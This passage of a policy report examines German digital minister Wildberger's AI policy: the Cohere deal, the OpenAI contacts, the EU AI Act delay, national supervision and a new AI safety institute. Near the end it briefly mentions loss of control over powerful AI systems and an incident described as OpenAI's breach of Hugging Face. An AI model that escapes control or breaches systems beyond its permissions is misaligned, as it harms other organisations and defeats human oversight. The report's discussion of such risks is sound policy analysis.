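Wildberger described the deal to parliament as the two companies growing together into a German-Canadian champion worth about $20 billion. The Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, is to be the infrastructure partner. He presented the deal as proof that his policy of supporting European AI was working. Menhard instead described it as a private company with closed models taking over a German one.

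The two accounts differ mainly in what they count as sovereignty. Germany lost something by the ownership test, because a Canadian company now owns one of its few developers of language models. Closed models also fail Horstmann's test. The deal looks best for customers who want a choice, since a larger Cohere using German data centres could be a serious alternative to American suppliers. That benefit depends on whether Cohere's models are good enough. The $20 billion valuation reflects what investors expect and is not evidence that authorities and companies will choose the models.

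### "Team Yes" and "Team No"

AI dominated the Digital Summit in Berlin in November 2026. In his keynote on the second day, Wildberger put people who raise doubts about AI in "Team No" and himself in "Team Yes", and invited everyone to join him, according to Menhard. He and his officials called for extensive deregulation, a clear strategy for computing power, and more AI so that Germany would not fall behind.

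Horstmann did not object to the government taking up AI and thought it important for politicians to steer the subject. But she complained that the summit had lacked substance and offered no positive vision of how AI could serve society. She wanted a debate about what Germany should and should not use AI for, and how to protect democracy, data and the environment. She said that simply demanding more AI only produces justified scepticism and fear.

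Kai Dittmann, head of policy at the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which brings court cases to defend fundamental rights, said the summit gave too little room to citizens' concerns, such as whether people can reach an authority online, whether it protects their privacy and whether they find reliable information. He also objected to leaving the question of who benefits from AI mainly to chief executives on a state-funded stage. Menhard reported that the organisers had either not invited civil society groups or moved them to side events.

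Wildberger had presented his aims differently. Euronews reported on 3 November that he wanted to bring people along on AI. His "Team Yes" slogan makes that harder because it groups people who reject AI with people who ask whether a particular system works. His own ministry asks that question in its pilot projects with AI agents, and Wildberger, who wants a nuclear-style watchdog for AI, has doubts of his own. The slogan may help prompt hesitant managers to act, but it poorly describes how his ministry works.

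### Contacts with OpenAI

Critics also question whom Wildberger listens to. LobbyControl, a group that campaigns for transparency in lobbying, published research with Corporate Europe Observatory in October 2026. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) describes a massive lobbying campaign against European data protection, which Germany and Ireland supported. *OpenAI-Chef Altman trifft Regierung* (Schöneberg, 2026), in the newspaper taz, reported that technology companies had met the federal government more than 100 times. Menhard, citing LobbyControl, attributed "personal connections" to Wildberger and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

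According to the government's list, Wildberger met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 25 June, 25 September and 22 October 2025, and a vice president of the company in December to discuss AI in the public sector. The list's annex contains 11 talks or panels between Wildberger and the non-European technology companies that the Greens had asked about. Four were with OpenAI, twice as many as with Amazon or Google. Altman also met Merz on 24 September, at OpenAI's request, and finance minister Lars Klingbeil the next day.

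In its answer, the government said that its members exchange information with many people as part of their duties. It has no obligation to record every contact, does not take minutes, and warned that the list might be incomplete. The meetings therefore look fairly ordinary for a digital minister, but without records of the discussions, outsiders can't check what OpenAI asked for. The list covers only non-European companies, so readers can't tell from it whether European developers or civil rights groups had less access.

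Wildberger called for looser data protection limits in May 2025, more than a month before his first listed meeting with Altman, which makes it less likely that Altman changed his mind on the issue. The CDU Economic Council is a more likely influence. Heise reported at the time that he gave up the council's vice presidency when he became minister but stayed on its executive committee. LobbyControl had already criticised his prominent role in the council.

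### The Die Zeit report

A separate dispute concerns Wildberger's own use of AI. Die Zeit reported in June 2026 that texts published in his name were probably largely AI-generated, though this is difficult to prove from the texts alone. Ministers also rarely write all their own articles and speeches, so an AI draft would more often replace an employee's work than the minister's own. Readers could still reasonably expect to be told, especially by a minister who wants the public to trust the state's use of AI.

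## Simplifying EU digital rules and supervising AI in Germany

Most of the rules Wildberger wants to loosen are EU law, so Germany can't change them on its own. The European Commission has to propose a change, and the European Parliament and the national governments in the Council have to agree on it. While he seeks looser rules, his ministry has also had to set up the authorities that enforce the AI Act in Germany.

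### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act bans a few practices and leaves most AI systems unregulated. For some systems, providers only have to meet transparency rules, such as making sure that chatbot users are told they are dealing with a machine. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines in two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by those laws, such as a toy or a medical device.

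The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. Before selling the system, the developer must also show that it complies. The easiest way is to follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that meets them is presumed to comply.

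The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini. Since August 2025 they have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce these duties, while national authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build with the models. A German authority can therefore act against a faulty hiring tool but can't fine the developer of the underlying model for breaching the model duties.

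### What Wildberger asked for

In June 2025, a month after taking office, Wildberger said that Germany was "very open" to longer deadlines for the AI Act because the technical standards were late, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025) reported from a ministers' meeting in Luxembourg. After weeks of negotiation between ministries, the German government formally asked for a delay. Its paper on simplifying EU digital law listed many changes to the AI Act, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. The most important was to delay the high-risk rules in both annexes by one year.

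France joined the request at the Franco-German summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, where its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said both governments supported a one-year delay, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime*. Sweden and Czechia had argued for later deadlines for months, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. Wildberger spoke more broadly, calling regulation too complicated and saying he wanted it to be smarter, heise online's *European Digital Summit* reported. He told a panel he hoped the Commission's proposal the next day would be "a big bold step in the right direction", according to Euronews (2025). The joint request was more modest, since a delay would postpone firms' obligations without changing them.

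Wildberger explained his reasons in a speech to the Bundestag on 20 March 2026, *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (2026). He described a Munich founder whose AI makes production up to 20 per cent more efficient. He said her first customer was in the United States because the legal framework there was faster and easier to apply. He warned that if Europe regulates away every risk in advance, others will set the standards, but he also said well-made EU rules can be an advantage for business.

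The founder's story is weak evidence against the AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in March 2026, and software that only makes a factory more efficient might never have counted as high-risk. Uncertainty about the coming rules could still have put off a German customer, and clearer definitions can solve that problem.

### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus in two parts, one on AI and one mainly on data. According to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and to Annex I systems twelve months after, with a latest possible date for each.

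Parliament and the Council agreed early to postpone the rules but disagreed about the AI Act's overlap with product laws. Twelve hours of talks in late April 2026 ended without a deal, as Bracy reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III would have started to apply. It sets fixed dates, which the law firm Cooley compared with the old ones.

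| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one test environment for AI ("regulatory sandbox") in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
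| Ban on AI systems for sexual images of real people without consent and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Germany got its main request in full, with the one-year delay it had asked for on Annex I and a delay four months longer on Annex III. It is harder to say how much of this Wildberger achieved, because several other governments wanted the same thing and the missing standards made some delay likely.

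The omnibus also narrows some rules. AI in a product that only assists users or optimises performance no longer automatically counts as high-risk, provided its failure would not endanger health or safety. This could help firms like the one in Wildberger's speech. AI in machinery moves from the full high-risk regime to machinery law. The Commission has to write the AI Act's requirements into that law, and the new requirements should apply by August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized get some of the relief that smaller ones already had. Employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

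Lawmakers rejected some of the Commission's other proposals. A developer that considers its Annex III system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it in an EU database, though with less paperwork. Lawmakers also restored a strict limit on using sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in AI.

The data part of the omnibus is moving separately and more slowly. It would amend laws including the GDPR (the EU's general data protection law) and the Data Act, according to the compliance website Agent Liability EU. The regulation adopted in July changes neither law. Wildberger wants looser data protection, but the BMDS does not lead on the GDPR, so he has less control over Germany's position here than on the AI Act.

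### Who gains from simplification

The best argument for the delay is the lack of standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated that month. Without the delay, firms would have had to prove compliance with hardly any agreed way to do so. If the remaining standards are late again, the fixed dates won't solve this problem, and lawmakers would have to choose between another delay and making firms prove compliance without those standards.

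Businesses also complained that overlapping rules and red tape made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Machinery manufacturers could indeed have faced two sets of safety requirements for the same system. Following one set should be cheaper, but manufacturers will still have to do most of the work if the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements faithfully. There is less evidence about smaller firms. When the European Union explained why it relaxed the training duty, it referred to data showing an extra burden, particularly for smaller enterprises, but gave no figures.

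Some critics think the omnibus does too little. The legal scholar Raposo thinks the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had only gained time. She is right that most of the high-risk duties will apply unchanged from December 2027. Wildberger also seems unsatisfied, since he called again for large-scale deregulation at the Digital Summit in November 2026, months after Germany got its delay.

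Other critics told Reuters that Europe was caving in to big technology companies. They have a point about rights. If an AI system unfairly rejects a job applicant in early 2027, she can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but the developer does not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight. People dealing with public authorities may wait longest for these protections, because the original Act already gave older high-risk systems intended for authorities until August 2030 to comply, and the omnibus did not shorten that deadline.

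The delay also put firms that had prepared on time at a disadvantage, because they had spent money to meet a deadline that changed in the final week, while competitors that waited saved that money. Until the law passed, Agent Liability EU advised firms to plan for both August 2026 and December 2027, which complicated their preparations.

The claim that large American providers gain most is only partly right. The duties for general-purpose models, which affect them most, did not change, and a German developer of hiring software benefits from the delay as much as an American one. But the AI Office is now the only supervisor for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. OpenAI can therefore deal with one authority for ChatGPT, while a German start-up that builds a product on OpenAI's model may face several national ones. The French developer Mistral gets the same advantage,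 but most companies large enough to build both the model and the system are American. However, the AI Office may supervise more strictly than a small national authority would.

Wildberger's ministry has been cautious about defending other EU rules on large platforms. The Greens asked how it worked with European partners to counter pressure against platform regulation. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, the government replied only that the BMDS uses "suitable opportunities" to say that Germany supports enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms.

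### Supervising AI in Germany

Member states had to name their AI Act authorities by August 2025. The BMDS had taken over the task from the justice ministry only three months earlier, and Germany missed the deadline by almost a year. The cabinet approved the BMDS's bill on 11 February 2026, and the law, known as the KI-MIG, has been in force since 29 July. Germany's delay was part of the problem that the omnibus was meant to address, because the EU gave the late naming of national authorities as one reason for the heavy burden on firms.

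The law relies on existing authorities and gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications, energy and other networks. The table shows which authority supervises what, based on descriptions by the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) and Cooley.

| Area | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Certain systems for managing workers, education and critical infrastructure | Bundesnetzagentur |
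| Product sectors that had no regulation before | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Products already under EU safety law | The authorities that already supervise them |
| Financial sector | BaFin, the financial regulator |
| Media | The states' media authorities |
| General-purpose models, and most systems by the same developer | European Commission |

The Bundesnetzagentur also coordinates the other authorities, takes complaints from the public and runs an advice service for firms. It is to set up a test environment where small firms in particular can try out AI systems under supervision.

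When the BMDS published its draft, Bitkom called this structure pragmatic and others called it a jungle, according to Table.Media's *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung*. Both descriptions fit, depending on the firm. A medical device maker keeps the authority that already supervises it. But a bank would answer to BaFin for an AI system that assesses loans and to the Bundesnetzagentur for one that selects job applicants. If its staff also use ChatGPT, the Commission supervises that.

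Bitkom had reservations too. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, said in Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) that the law would decide whether the AI Act became a project for innovation or for bureaucracy in Germany. Wildberger told the Bundestag that he had chosen not to create a new "AI super-authority" with huge overheads, and that the constitution limits how far the federal government can centralise supervision. But the law lets the states voluntarily hand their powers to the Bundesnetzagentur, which will make the system simpler if many do so.

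Whether it works also depends on staff. In its bill, the government estimated the Bundesnetzagentur's staff costs for its new specialist tasks at about €3.7 million a year, according to the Deutscher Bundestag, enough to pay for a few dozen people. The delay of the high-risk rules helps, because the authority's largest task now begins only in December 2027. National authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August, EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported, so the Bundesnetzagentur already has to enforce the bans and transparency rules in its areas.

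### The AI safety institute

Germany has also decided to found an institute that tests advanced AI models. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the National Security Council, a cabinet committee led by the chancellor, approved it on 8 June 2026, and the government formally launched it in Berlin on 31 August. The decision came more than two years after Germany signed an international statement in Seoul supporting such institutes. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's model Claude Mythos against German banks had brought the issue wider attention.

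For now the institute is a virtual body made up of staff from two existing agencies. The BSI covers cybersecurity and the Bundesnetzagentur covers safety more broadly, including the possible loss of control over powerful systems. The institute has no regulatory powers. The government plans to expand it later but has not settled its legal form, exact mandate or future location. Munich and Saarbrücken are among the cities that have campaigned to host it.

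Wildberger said the institute should follow the British model and bring together world-class experts, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). At the launch, he said Germany needed an institute that could move as fast as the technology, and interior minister Alexander Dobrindt stressed that AI must remain controllable, according to the business promotion agency Invest in Berlin.

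Hiring such experts will be difficult on civil service pay. The British institute has £66 million a year and pays more than the rest of the civil service. Pralle and colleagues suggest a state-owned company like the innovation agency SPRIND, which a special law allows to pay above the usual scales. In *AI Security Institute* (2026), Bitkom asked for at least €100 million for the first two years and wanted the BMDS to take the lead.

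Groups with quite different interests support the institute. KIRA, a research centre that studies AI risks, has lobbied for an independent scientific institute without regulatory powers, according to its register entry, *AI Security Institute* (2025). OpenAI stated in its own entry, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), that it supports a German institute and is contributing its experience from abroad. It registered this lobbying on 5 August 2026, two months after the government's decision, so the entry is not evidence that OpenAI brought the decision about. But the institute would test models like OpenAI's, so the company has an interest in how the government defines the mandate, which is still open.

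An institute that can't impose fines is convenient for developers, but the design also makes sense because the institute needs access to models before their release, and developers give that access voluntarily. Pralle and colleagues warn that developers may hold back while the Bundesnetzagentur is part of the institute, because it could use what it learns to ask the Commission to act against them. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies.

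Wildberger's view of AI risk has become harder to reconcile with voluntary cooperation. In his March speech he worried about jobs and about children leaving their thinking to chatbots, and he called safety "our moat", meaning that trustworthy products would give German firms an advantage in fields such as health care and industry. This commercial incentive works when customers bear the risk and will pay to reduce it, but not for an incident like OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July, where the damage fell on another company. In September he called for a nuclear-style global authority, which would go well beyond voluntary testing.

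His new institute can find dangerous capabilities in AI models but can't order a developer to fix them. For Wählisch, one of the most important open questions is what happens after such a discovery. The government could warn ministries and operators of critical infrastructure, or pass the findings to the Commission, which can act against the developer. But if it passes on confidential results, developers may refuse to let the institute test their next models.
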